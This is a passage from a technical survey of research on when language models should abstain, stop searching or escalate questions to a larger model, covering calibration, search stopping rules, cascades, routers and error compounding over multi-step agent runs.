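Across the nine models, TPC averaged 382 without search and 765 with it. With search, the models answered 58% of questions correctly, so a TPC of 765 is about 450 tokens per question. That is less than the paper counts for a single search, so if it applied its weights throughout, the models answered many questions without searching. When six of the models searched a noisy collection of web text instead of Wikipedia, their TPC was 3.6 times as high, with almost the same accuracy and abstention. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, which is built for long investigations, had a TPC of about 38,900.

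On an answerable question, TPC counts both a wrong answer and an "I don't know" as incorrect, so it gives a model no credit for abstaining when it would have been wrong. This matters when comparing a model that abstains with one that guesses, so a builder who uses TPC should count wrong answers separately.

Xie and colleagues tried four remedies that require no training. The table gives averages over six models with search.

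| Remedy | Right answers | Correct abstentions | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Instruction that abstaining is acceptable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Examples of abstention in the prompt | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Separate check of whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Synthetic negative documents | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

On average, the examples raised accuracy by 13.2 points on unanswerable questions and lowered it by 1.8 points on answerable ones. If both kinds of correct response are worth the same, the examples improve overall results when more than 12% of users' questions are unanswerable. Some losses were larger than average, though. For example, the plain instruction lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on answerable questions by 5.5 points.

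### How a search can inflate confidence

A system might decide when to stop searching by asking the model how sure it is after each search. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that a search can distort the confidence the model reports. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, in three setups: without tools, with a prompt to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The table shows the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three setups.

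| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems), code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and a passage that shares words with the question can seem to support the model's answer even when it addresses a different question.

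The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and the two tools were also used on different kinds of question. When the researchers only prompted the model to use code, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63.4% to 48.6%, so its lower confidence may partly reflect code that visibly failed. But the trained model was more accurate, at 77.0%, and still less confident in its errors. Even so, a confidence of 0.87 in wrong answers is too high to signal that they are wrong.

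The stated confidence also discriminated poorly. After the search training, its AUROC was 0.60 on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA. MASH, the method that penalises each search, left it almost unchanged at 0.61 and 0.60. Training the model to judge when a search is worthwhile evidently didn't teach it to recognise when the results had failed to answer the question.

Xuan and colleagues obtained better scores by adding the stated confidence q, between 0 and 1, to the training reward:

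- right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂q²

With both weights β set to 1, a right answer with 90% confidence earns 1.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 with 90% confidence and 0.04 with 20% confidence. Any right answer earns at least 1 and any wrong answer at most 0, so the model can't score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence. An earlier reward without this gap raised the AUROC on Natural Questions to 0.94 but cut accuracy from 43.1% to 22.3%. With the new reward, the AUROC was 0.70 and accuracy was 45.5%.

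A builder who can't retrain the model should at least set its confidence threshold using answers the model gave after searching, because a threshold tuned on answers given without searching will let through too many errors.

### Judging a source useless and searching it anyway

Sometimes the model recognises that a search has failed but keeps searching. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested this with seven agents: four Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, and Search-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to search. Each agent had eight actions, including its final answer, to solve a HotpotQA question from a small set of documents.

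The researchers could make the search tool fail by having it return paragraphs from unrelated questions. It failed throughout some runs. In others, it recovered after one to three bad results or failed only from the third result on. To find out how an agent judged each result, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy whether the latest result was useful. The question never appeared in the original conversation, so it couldn't affect the run.

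Six of the seven agents called a failed source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. The seventh, Claude Sonnet 5, is excluded because the researchers had not saved most of its judgments. Four of the six also rated paragraphs with the needed facts useful 77% to 98% of the time when those paragraphs first appeared, so they weren't calling everything useless. Search-R1 called nearly everything useless, including 89% of real results.

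After judging five search results in a row useless, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of the questions. On the rest, they kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions and went on to answer only one of them. When the harness made it answer immediately at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

#### The time-matched contrast

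An agent that answers late may be reacting to a run of useless results, or it may simply stop after a certain number of steps. To distinguish the two, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions made at the same step:

Δ = P(answer, if every result so far was judged useless) − P(answer, if the latest result was judged useless but an earlier one useful)

Suppose two runs have each produced five results. In one, the agent judged all five useless, and in the other it judged only the second useful. If agents answer in 40% of runs like the first and 10% of runs like the second, Δ is +0.30. An agent that always answers after its fifth result would answer in both runs, so its Δ is 0. A simpler measure, which compares answering after four or five failures with answering after one or two, gave a simulated agent of that kind +0.50.

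The published Δ averages the difference over decisions after three to six results. Without help, all four Qwen and Llama models had a negative Δ, from −0.02 to −0.11. A negative value could be sensible, because an agent that found something useful earlier has more reason to answer. After the researchers separated out that effect, each further useless result still lowered the chance of answering by one or two percentage points in the three smaller models. Only Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted when it stopped to fit the evidence, and only partly, scoring +0.12 on a related measure.

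#### Prompts that changed the timing only

Zhang and colleagues tried giving the agents more information:

- Permission to answer from memory made Qwen3-8B answer sooner, whatever it had found. When the source would have recovered after three failures, it answered before seeing a real result on 55% of questions.
- When the prompt stated the limit of eight actions, the three smaller models gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last one. With a limit of 16, they typically waited for the sixteenth action and were no more successful.
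- When the prompt told the agents to answer after five useless results in a row, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly complied. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of their judgments.
- A stated price for each search left the smaller models answering at the deadline.
- A running count of useless results, shown at every step, left Δ negative in all three models tested.

Some of these prompts still improved the scores because they led agents to answer at the deadline rather than not at all. Qwen2.5-7B solved 32.8% of questions when told its limit and 19.2% otherwise. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with a stated price than with the harness rule that the researchers recommend. The prompts mostly failed to make agents decide when to stop based on the evidence, so these agents would waste more searches when the limit was generous.

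The prompts in the Apple and Duke study were more successful, perhaps because they addressed a different problem. A model can often identify that a question about 2030 has no answer from the question alone, but to give up on a broken source, it has to keep track of several results and act on them together.

#### Letting the harness stop the search

In the rule that worked, the harness counts how many results in a row the agent judges useless. After five, it withdraws the search tools, and the agent can only give its final answer. The table shows average success across six conditions, ranging from a working source to one that always fails, and success with the always-failing source alone.

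| Agent | All conditions, unaided | All conditions, with rule | Failed source, unaided | Failed source, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 23.7% | 4.3% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 47.4% | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 57.2% | 2.7% | 26.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1% | 59.8% | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (100 questions) | 63.2% | 65.3% | 40.0% | 51.0% |

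Search-R1 also gained 2.4 points over all conditions. Claude Sonnet 5's overall gain of about two points could be due to chance. For the four Qwen and Llama models, Δ rose to between +0.33 and +0.37, as expected when the harness imposes the rule. Doubling the limit on actions did not delay these models' answers, which is a more informative result. The gains also persisted on 300 new questions.

However, the scoring favors the rule because a wrong answer and no answer both earn zero, so forcing an answer can't lose points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 114 right answers and 170 that were not right, and the smallest models were right only 15% to 17% of the time when made to answer at that point. If a wrong answer lost as many points as a right answer earned, abstaining on all such questions would score higher than forcing answers. The experiment supports a rule for when to stop searching, but it doesn't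 show that the agent should then guess.

The rule's value also depends on how the source fails. When the useless results were unrelated to the question, the agents' own judgments worked about as well as a crude word-overlap test, which marked a result useless if its opening contained fewer than a quarter of the question's main words. When the results were on topic but unhelpful, the agents' judgments did better, raising success to between 14% and 19% in the three smaller models, against 6% to 14% for word overlap. Real search results that fail are probably more often on topic but unhelpful, so the model's ability to recognize a useless result does seem to offer a benefit beyond word overlap.

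Zhang and colleagues chose the limit of five for sources that recovered within three failures. When they tested a source that recovered after five, the rule stopped just too soon and lowered Qwen3-8B's success by 21 points and Qwen3-32B's by 14. The judgments also added three to five short model calls per question. For three of the four Qwen and Llama models, the harness could avoid these calls by scanning the agent's written reasoning for phrases dismissing the result, with almost no loss of success. This failed for Qwen2.5-7B because it rarely wrote such phrases.

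### A stopping procedure

A builder can combine the parts that worked in these studies, and let the harness make the decision to stop:

1. Before the first search, ask the model whether the question has an answer and includes the necessary details. Put a few examples of abstention in the prompt. If a detail is missing, ask the user for it.
2. After each search, use a separate model call to compare the question with all the text found so far. It should report whether the text settles the question, what is still missing, and whether the latest result was useful.
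3. If the text settles the question, draft an answer and go to step 6.
4. If the latest result was useful but something is missing, reset the count of useless results to zero and search for the missing item.
5. If the latest result was useless, add one to the count and try a different query. When the count reaches a limit k, switch to another source and restart the count. If there is no other source, or the total number of searches reaches a fixed cap, withdraw the search tool and draft an answer.
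6. Estimate the probability p that the draft is right from the sufficiency verdict and the model's confidence, using a formula fitted to past answers given after a search. Give the answer if p is above w / (v + w), where v is the value of a right answer and w the cost of a wrong one. Otherwise, abstain or escalate.

The earlier comparison of answering with abstaining gives a threshold for step 6 of 50% when an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, and 75% when it does three times as much. If the draft would lead to an irreversible action, the system needs the stricter checks described in a later section.

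In the example of the 1960s film, the page lists the cast but not the director, so step 4 applies and the model searches for the director using the film's title. If several queries in a row then return only pages about other films, the harness ends the search. The model may still have a tentative answer from memory, and step 6 determines whether the user sees that name.

Developers can set k from the system's own records. Suppose that another search finds something useful 30% of the time after one useless result, 12% after three in a row and 4% after four. If a useful result is worth 0.5 on average and each search carries a penalty of 0.05, the expected benefit of one more search is 0.15 after one useless result, 0.06 after three and 0.02 after four. The harness should therefore stop after four, when the expected benefit falls below the penalty. If the records show that the search tool often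 finds something useful after a longer run of useless results, k should be higher.

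## Passing hard questions to a larger model

A search can supply missing facts, but it does little for a question that needs better reasoning, such as a long arithmetic problem. A system can escalate those questions to a larger model. (A later section covers escalation to a person.) A cascade of two models handles each question in four steps:

1. The small model answers, and the harness records a signal of doubt, such as the entropy of the answer's tokens.
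2. The harness compares the signal with a threshold.
3. If the signal is below the threshold, the user gets the small model's answer.
4. Otherwise, the large model answers the question, and its answer replaces the small model's.

If a call costs C_s for the small model and C_l for the large one, and the system escalates a share r of questions, the average cost per question is

cascade cost = C_s + r × C_l

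A router makes the choice before either model has answered:

1. The router reads the question and estimates how much better the large model would do on it.
2. If the estimate is above a threshold, only the large model answers. Otherwise, only the small one does.

router cost = (1 − r) × C_s + r × C_l

Compared with a cascade, a router saves one small-model call on every escalated question, so the user waits for one model instead of two. Running the router adds a little overhead. It also can't use the small model's answer or the probabilities behind it, which may reveal uncertainty that isn't apparent from the question's wording.

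Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, credit FrugalGPT, a 2023 system, with making cascades of language models popular. FrugalGPT learned confidence thresholds for a set of commercial models, and its paper reported large savings at the same quality. The later systems Hybrid LLM and RouteLLM are trained routers.

### Four kinds of question

Suppose that a builder runs both models on the same 1,000 questions and counts the outcomes:

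| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 600 | 50 |
| Small model wrong | 200 | 150 |

The small model alone gets 650 right and the large one 800. Escalation rescues the answer on 200 questions and harms it on 50. It changes nothing about the score on the other 750. If a small call costs 1 unit and a large call 10, the possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Large calls | Right | Cost |
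|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0 | 650 | 1,000 |
| Cascade, random escalation | 350 | about 702 | 4,500 |
| Cascade, perfect detector of small-model errors | 350 | 850 | 4,500 |
| Cascade, perfect detector of rescues | 200 | 850 | 3,000 |
| Router, perfect prediction of rescues | 200 | 850 | 2,800 |
| Large model only | 1,000 | 800 | 10,000 |

Random escalation gains little because the average escalated question adds only 0.15 right answers (0.20 from rescues minus 0.05 from harms). Either perfect detector yields 50 more right answers than the large model because it never escalates a question the small model has already answered correctly. The error detector uses 1,500 more units than the rescue detector because it also escalates the 150 questions neither model can answer.

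If the small model guesses without signalling doubt, the harness can only escalate at random, always or never. Abstention gives the harness a basis for choosing which questions to escalate, though real signals are imperfect. Suppose the signal flags 70% of the small model's errors, whether or not the large model could correct them, and 20% of its right answers. The cascade then escalates 375 questions, with 140 rescues and 10 harms, and gets 780 right using 4,750 units. The large model alone gets 20 more right but uses more than twice as many units.

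### Predicting rescue minus harm

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rescue Routing*, train a cascade to predict rescues and harms directly. Their score for a question x is

G(x) = P(small wrong, large right) − P(small right, large wrong)

This equals the large model's chance of being right minus the small model's, because the chance that both are right cancels out. It is therefore the q − p in the earlier handover rule, with the large model as the helper.

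If the budget allows a fixed number of escalations, escalating the questions with the highest G gives the highest expected accuracy. The cascade's expected accuracy is the small model's accuracy plus the average gain per question, which is the sum of G over the escalated questions divided by the total number of questions. Replacing an escalated question with one that has a higher G therefore raises expected accuracy. An error detector may choose different questions because it ranks them by the small model's chance of being wrong. Suppose that chance is 80% on question A and 50% on question B. The chances of rescue and harm are 10% and 2% on A, and 30% and 5% on B. The error detector escalates A first, for an expected gain of 0.08, although escalating B would gain 0.25.

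Wang and colleagues run both models on questions with known answers and label each question as a rescue, a harm or neither. They then train one small classifier to predict rescues and another to predict harms. The classifiers' inputs include the small model's probabilities for the answer options, the gap between the top two, the entropy, the length of the prompt and the type of task. In use, the harness subtracts the predicted harm from the predicted rescue and escalates the question if the result is above a threshold set for the budget.

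The test used multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. The small model, Qwen3-4B, answered 61.8% correctly, and the large one, Qwen3-8B, answered 68.9% correctly. The table shows the cascade's accuracy when it escalated a quarter or half of the questions.

| Signal | 25% escalated | 50% escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 65.4 |
| Entropy | 65.2 | 67.3 |
| Predicted small-model error | 66.1 | 68.1 |
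| Predicted rescue only | 66.5 | 68.7 |
| Predicted rescue minus harm | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The scores fall in the order the theory predicts, but the differences are small. With about 2,600 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The paper's breakdown of rescues per escalated call also implies more rescues than the test set contains, so the result needs confirmation. The training gives extra weight to whichever event is rarer, which inflates predicted harms more than predicted rescues. The difference between the two predictions therefore doesn't accurately estimate the gain unless the builder recalibrates it.

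At 50% escalation, the cascade was slightly more accurate than the large model alone, but it was also slower. A cascade costs less than always using the large model only if

C_l / C_s > 1 / (1 − r)

If a cascade escalates half of its questions (r = 0.5), it saves time only when the large model takes more than twice as long as the small one. Qwen3-8B took only 1.53 times as long as Qwen3-4B, so the cascade was slower than Qwen3-8B alone, taking 1.77 times as long as Qwen3-4B. With this pair, a cascade saves time only if it escalates less than about 35% of questions. At 25%, it was 10% faster than the large model and 1.3 points less accurate.

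### Comparing the calibrated confidence of two models

A pipeline can also estimate the gain from escalation without training a new classifier. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, calibrate the small and large models on questions with known answers and group those questions by the small model's confidence. In each group, they subtract the small model's average confidence from the large model's. The small model then answers each new question, and the harness looks up the group that matches the small model's confidence. If the difference for that group is large enough, the harness escalates the question to the large model.

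Calibration matters here because the method compares two models' confidence. If the large model were overconfident and the small one were not, the uncorrected difference would exaggerate the benefit of escalation. Calibrating Llama 8B on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, cut its expected calibration error on new questions from 0.183 to 0.090.

Suppose that in one group of questions the small model's calibrated confidence averages 20% and the large model's 30%, while in another the averages are 50% and 75%. A plain threshold on the small model's confidence would escalate the first group before the second. Hao and colleagues' method would escalate the second group first, because the expected gain is 25 points there and 10 in the first. The two approaches escalate the same questions if the large model's advantage falls steadily as the small model's confidence rises.

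One study tested a cascade that escalates questions from Llama 8B to Llama 70B. It measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the cascade closed, averaged over every possible share of escalated questions. Random escalation scores 0.5 on this measure. The calibrated cascade scored 0.70 on MMLU, 0.75 on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, and between 0.66 and 0.69 on a set of short programming tasks, depending on the calibration method.

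It also beat a router built with RouteLLM's method on all five language benchmarks. Both systems sent the same share of questions to the large model, so the comparison doesn't count the cascade's extra small-model calls on escalated questions. Because the two models differ so much in size, those calls should add little computation. The method needs a usable confidence score, which Hao and colleagues acknowledge is harder to define for open-ended answers than for multiple choice.

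### Five ways to misjudge a signal

Pishehvar and colleagues tested semantic entropy as an escalation signal, computing it from up to ten of the small model's answers. They found that several of their early successes were illusory, and they warn of five mistakes.

One mistake is to report an AUROC without stating what the signal was supposed to detect. On 250 GSM8K problems, with Gemma-3 models of 1 and 12 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 for detecting the small model's errors but 0.734 for detecting rescues, the problems that only the large model solved. Both models were right on 28.4% of the problems, only the small one on 8.8%, only the large one on 20.0%, and neither on 42.8%. The AUROC was lower for rescues because the small model's answers are likely to disagree with one another on a problem it can't solve, whether or not the large model can solve it.

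A builder can also mistake a measure of a question's difficulty for a measure of the model's knowledge. On 96 invented arithmetic problems, semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. A simple program that multiplied the number of digits by the number of operations scored 0.839 and 0.830 without calling a model, so taking ten samples per question gave no consistent advantage. On GSM8K, the comparable measure of difficulty was the number of calculation steps in the reference solution, which a live system would not have. That measure scored only 0.649, so semantic entropy did add information there.

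Some benchmarks leave almost no room for a cascade to beat the large model. A perfect cascade's lead in accuracy over the large model equals the share of questions that only the small model gets right. On the arithmetic problems, this share was 2.1%, although the large model was far more accurate overall. Pishehvar and colleagues advise checking this share before running a full experiment. But even if it were zero, a perfect rescue detector would still match the large model's accuracy at a much lower cost.

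The cost of the signal is easy to overlook, because the system incurs it on every question, including those it doesn't escalate. With k samples from the small model, and a large call that costs γ times as much as a small one, the cascade is cheaper than the large model only if

γ > k / (1 − r)

On GSM8K, the most accurate cascade sampled the small model ten times per problem and escalated 56% of problems to the large model. It answered 52.8% correctly, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone, but it was more expensive. Judged by parameter count, the large model cost about 12 times as much as the small one. If one small-model sample costs 1 unit, the cascade cost 16.7 units per problem and the large model alone cost 12. The cascade would have saved money only if the large model had cost more than about 23 times as much as the small one.

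Reducing the number of samples solved most of this problem. With five samples instead of ten, the AUROC for detecting errors was almost unchanged (0.865 against 0.862 in the same experiment), but with three it fell to 0.791. With five samples, a cascade that combined semantic entropy with token confidence used 9.8 units, 18% fewer than the large model. It answered 50.8% of the problems correctly, against the large model's 48.4%, but with only 250 problems that difference could be chance.

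A signal that works on one benchmark may not work on another. Token confidence detected the small model's errors on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.647. On the invented arithmetic problems, its four AUROCs for errors and rescues were between 0.38 and 0.43, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The model tended to be more confident in its wrong answers. Pishehvar and colleagues suggest that hard problems led to longer written reasoning, whose predictable connecting words raised the average probability per token, but they did not test this. None of the four results differed reliably from 0.5 on its own. The paper treats them as independent, but all four came from the same 96 problems. Small tests can also be misleading. A pilot with 15 problems had given token confidence an AUROC of 0.857.

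A signal that takes less compute failed to transfer in the same way. The system looked up similar past questions, instead of sampling answers, and checked whether the large model had answered them correctly. This predicted the large model's success with an AUROC of 0.908 on the invented problems and 0.518 on GSM8K. The researchers expected the drop because they had already found that the most similar invented problems were nearly always equally difficult. The lookup was therefore only another way to measure difficulty, which is much harder to infer from the wording of a GSM8K problem.

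The positive result on GSM8K also has a weakness, because 48.4% is a low score on school arithmetic for a 12-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-4B, a third of the size, did far better on GSM8K in the tool-use experiments described earlier. The limit of 256 tokens per answer may have cut off some of the large model's reasoning, in which case a higher limit would have produced more rescues and fewer harms.

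### When neither model knows the answer

Pishehvar and colleagues also tried PopQA, a set of questions, many about obscure subjects, that Mallen and colleagues used to test retrieval. In a preliminary sample, the large model answered 28% of the questions correctly, including all of the 12% that the small model got right. Both models were wrong on the other 72%.

Escalation could help with at most 16% of these questions. Most of the others required facts that neither model had learned, so a larger model of this kind would not help, but a document containing the fact might. A system that can do both should therefore search when the model is uncertain because of an obscure name, and escalate when the difficulty is a long chain of reasoning. However, the sample came from open models of modest size, and a much larger model would presumably know more of the facts.

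The same preliminary test exposed a fault in the grading. The software at first searched only the last sentence of each answer for the right name. If a model named the person correctly and then added a sentence about his career, the software marked the answer wrong. Fixing this raised one model's score from 4% to 12% and the other's from 12% to 28%. An error like this can make both models seem less accurate, and escalation less useful, than they are.

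### How well small models flag their own errors

The best evidence from recent commercial models comes from Khan Academy, an online education provider. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) used models to judge whether high-school students had explained a mathematical idea correctly in a conversation. Three experts had also judged each of the 2,100 cases. A small model gave its verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the system could pass the case to a larger model from the same company.

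| Small model | Distinct confidence values | AUROC | Agreement with experts, small model | Agreement with experts, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 0.857 | 0.783 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 36 | 0.757 | 0.677 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.678 | 0.740 | 0.810 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best cascade scored 0.802 and its large model scored 0.819, but the cascade cost 76% less and had 61% less delay. Its small model, Haiku, scored 0.783 alone, so the cascade closed only about half of a small gap. The cascade built on GPT-5.4 nano also agreed no detectably less than its large model. With Gemini, no threshold could close the gap, because the small model gave almost every verdict nearly the same confidence.

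It can be harder to tell from token probabilities when a much smaller model is wrong. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested models of 360 million to 1 billion parameters on five benchmarks. In 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and benchmark, the average token entropy was below 0.01 bits. The models usually replied with a single letter or word and gave it nearly all the probability, whether it was right or wrong.

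Asking the same question five times often revealed uncertainty that token entropy missed. On one question, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose D with a token entropy of zero, but its five samples were D, A, B, D and C. The system escalated the question to the larger model, which correctly chose B. This method used more tokens than a single answer in all 35 combinations, typically about 640 per question instead of 2 to 120. It also failed with Gemma3-1B, which repeated the same wrong answers and so was almost never flagged.

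Mudgal reports gains of up to 50 percentage points from escalation, but these are unreliable. Each test had only 20 to 50 questions, and several models scored 0% to 8% on WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would give about 50%. The software probably misread many of their answers. The comparison also leaves out the larger model on its own, so it can't show whether choosing which questions to escalate was better than escalating them all. Near-zero average entropy is a reason to be cautious about the signal, but very small differences could still put the answers in the right order.

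### Uneven effects across tasks and languages

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* that small models' probabilities can be informative on some tasks and useless on others. They paired a small and a large model from each of three families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2), all with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and tested them on multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The signal was the gap in probability between the small model's two most probable answers.

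The average AUROC for detecting rescues was 0.705 for identifying a text's topic, 0.612 for reading comprehension, and 0.510 for questions that required knowledge and reasoning. When the system escalated half of the questions, the signal beat random escalation by 2.5 to 5.6 points on topics and 1.4 to 4.7 points on reading comprehension. On knowledge and reasoning, only the Llama pair reliably beat random escalation, by 1.1 points.

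The large models corrected the small models' answers on 15% to 18% of all the knowledge and reasoning questions, so escalation could have improved some results. But the small models were often confidently wrong, missing 63% to 86% of even the fifth of questions on which they were most confident.

A single threshold for all four languages also escalated questions in some languages more often than in others. When half of all questions were escalated, the share escalated differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. English had the lowest share in five of the nine combinations of task and model family. On average, 44% of English questions were escalated, compared with 51% to 53% for the other three languages. The small models tended to be more confident in English, including on some questions where the large model would have corrected their answers.

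Escalating half of the questions in each language separately raised average accuracy in English from 61.1% to 62.5% and lowered it by 0.3 to 0.6 points in the other languages. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Equal shares may not be the right target, because the large model may help more in some languages than in others. But a builder can try separate thresholds at little risk, and can run the same test on other groups of users or kinds of question.

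Hossen and colleagues also measured time and energy use, which the number of escalations only roughly predicts. When the cascades escalated 25% of questions, they took 28% to 58% less time than the large models alone. At 50%, they took 1% to 32% less time, and their energy use ranged from 37% lower to slightly higher. A cascade can lose these savings if the questions it escalates are unusually long.

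### Letting the small model abstain for the whole cascade

Escalating a question is wasteful when neither model can answer it, and a cascade can avoid some of these escalations by abstaining early. Zellinger and colleagues tested early abstention with the two thresholds described at the start. The lower threshold lets the small model abstain for the whole cascade.

In the example of 1,000 questions, the perfect error detector escalates 350, of which the large model gets 200 right and 150 wrong. Suppose the cascade instead abstains on 75 of these 350 because confidence is very low, and the large model would have got 60 of them wrong and 15 right. The cascade then ends with 835 right answers, 90 wrong answers and 75 unanswered questions, and it uses 3,750 units instead of 4,500.

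Zellinger and colleagues tested whether smaller models' confidence could predict when a larger model would abstain. In each of three cascades, they set the largest model to abstain on the 20% or 30% of questions where it was least confident. The predictions were better than chance and often highly accurate in the clearest cases, but catching every abstention would have required many more false alarms.

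They then compared early abstention with abstention by the last model only, using 16 pairs of Llama 3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 models on six benchmarks. On average, early abstention had these effects:

- cost fell by 13.0%
- the error rate fell by 5.0%, from 13.7% to 13.0% of all questions
- the share of questions without an answer rose by 4.1 percentage points
- the combined loss, which weighs errors, cost and abstentions, fell by 2.2%

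The benefit came mostly where cost mattered and users didn't much mind getting no answer. It was largest for summarising news articles, where the loss fell by 7.3%. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the loss rose by 2.0%, possibly because a large model can answer many factual questions that a small one can't, so the small model's failure is a weaker predictor of the large one's.

In principle, early abstention should never do worse than letting only the last model abstain, because setting the small model's abstention threshold to zero turns early abstention off. The higher losses must therefore come from imperfect tuning. Each cascade had only about 300 training questions for tuning its thresholds, and early abstention adds another threshold to fit. A builder with few labelled questions should start by letting only the last model abstain.

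### Checks to run before setting a threshold

These experiments suggest a series of checks, all of which can use one set of questions from the system's own users:

1. **Count the four outcomes.** Run both models on every question and count how often both are right, only one is right, or neither is. Read a sample of the answers marked wrong to make sure that the grading works. Use several hundred questions if possible. With the proportions in the example, the large model's 15-point advantage has a standard error of nearly 5 points on 100 questions and 1.5 points on 1,000.
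2. **See what escalation could gain.** The share of questions that only the large model gets right is the most that a cascade can add to the small model's accuracy. If most of the small model's errors fall where neither model is right, try retrieval or a different large model first.
3. **Measure the full cost.** Include repeated samples, the small-model call on escalated questions, and the length of the questions that the signal selects. Use measured prices and delays, since parameter counts give only a rough ratio. If k / (1 − r) is higher than the cost ratio of the two models, use fewer samples, escalate less often or call the large model directly.
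4. **Test the signal on rescues.** Compute its AUROC for questions that only the large model gets right, as well as for the small model's errors. Compare it with something that needs no model call, such as the question's length or the size of its numbers. If the signal does no better, use the simpler measure in a router.
5. **Look at each group separately.** Check how often the system would escalate for each language and type of question, and how accurate it would be. If one group does worse under a shared threshold, try a separate one.
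6. **Choose the threshold on half of the questions.** Discard every threshold for which another is both cheaper and more accurate. From the rest, take the cheapest one that stays within an acceptable distance of the large model's accuracy. Burleigh allowed a loss of 0.02 in kappa.
7. **Measure the result on the other half.** Compare the cascade with the small model alone, the large model alone, and random escalation of the same share of questions. Repeat the test when either model or the mix of questions changes.

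## Containing errors over many steps

A cascade or a search trigger handles one question at a time. An agent may need dozens of steps to finish a task, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. In the simplest model, each step is right with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability

p^n

At 98% per step, a run of 20 steps succeeds 67% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

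number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

With a success rate of 50%, a run can last 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Once steps are fairly reliable, a small improvement in each one allows a much longer run.

An abstention signal can provide such an improvement. Suppose the signal flags half of the wrong steps and the help it triggers repairs 80% of those. That removes 40% of the errors, so the error rate per step falls from 2% to 1.2%. A run of 20 steps then succeeds about 79% of the time, and the length at which half of runs succeed rises from 34 steps to 57.

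The signal will also flag some correct steps. If it flags 5% of them, each step has a 1% chance of a true flag (0.02 × 0.5) and a 4.9% chance of a false one (0.98 × 0.05). The harness interrupts the run about 1.2 times on average, and about one flag in six marks a real error. A guessing model gives no flags, so the harness would have to choose at random which steps to interrupt. With the same number of interruptions, success would rise only from 67% to 68%.

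False alarms waste effort and can also introduce errors, because help can make a correct step wrong, as searches and larger models sometimes did in earlier experiments. The last column of the table assumes that this happens to 5% of the correct steps that receive help.

| Correct steps flagged | Interruptions per run | Flags that mark a real error | Success, harmless help | Success, help that spoils 5% |
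|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 51% | 79% | 78% |
| 2% | 0.6 | 34% | 79% | 77% |
| 5% | 1.2 | 17% | 79% | 75% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 9% | 79% | 71% |
| 20% | 4.1 | 5% | 79% | 64% |

With this amount of harm, acting on the signal hurts more than it helps once it flags more than about 16% of correct steps. A harness could make a model that guesses get help at every step. This gives 92% success if help is harmless, but only 34% if it spoils 5% of correct steps. False alarms also become more of a problem as agents improve. If accuracy rises to 99.8% per step and the signal stays the same, only 2% of its flags mark real errors.

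### Where the simple model breaks

These figures illustrate the trade-off but are poor predictions of how a real agent would perform. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over many steps.

Errors tend to cluster. A task that confuses an agent at one step will probably confuse it at others, while an easy task may produce no errors at all. In the extreme case, where all the errors fall in 2% of runs, accuracy could still average 98% per step, but 98% of runs would succeed, instead of the 67% expected over 20 steps with independent errors. A builder therefore can't calculate how often whole tasks succeed from step accuracy alone.

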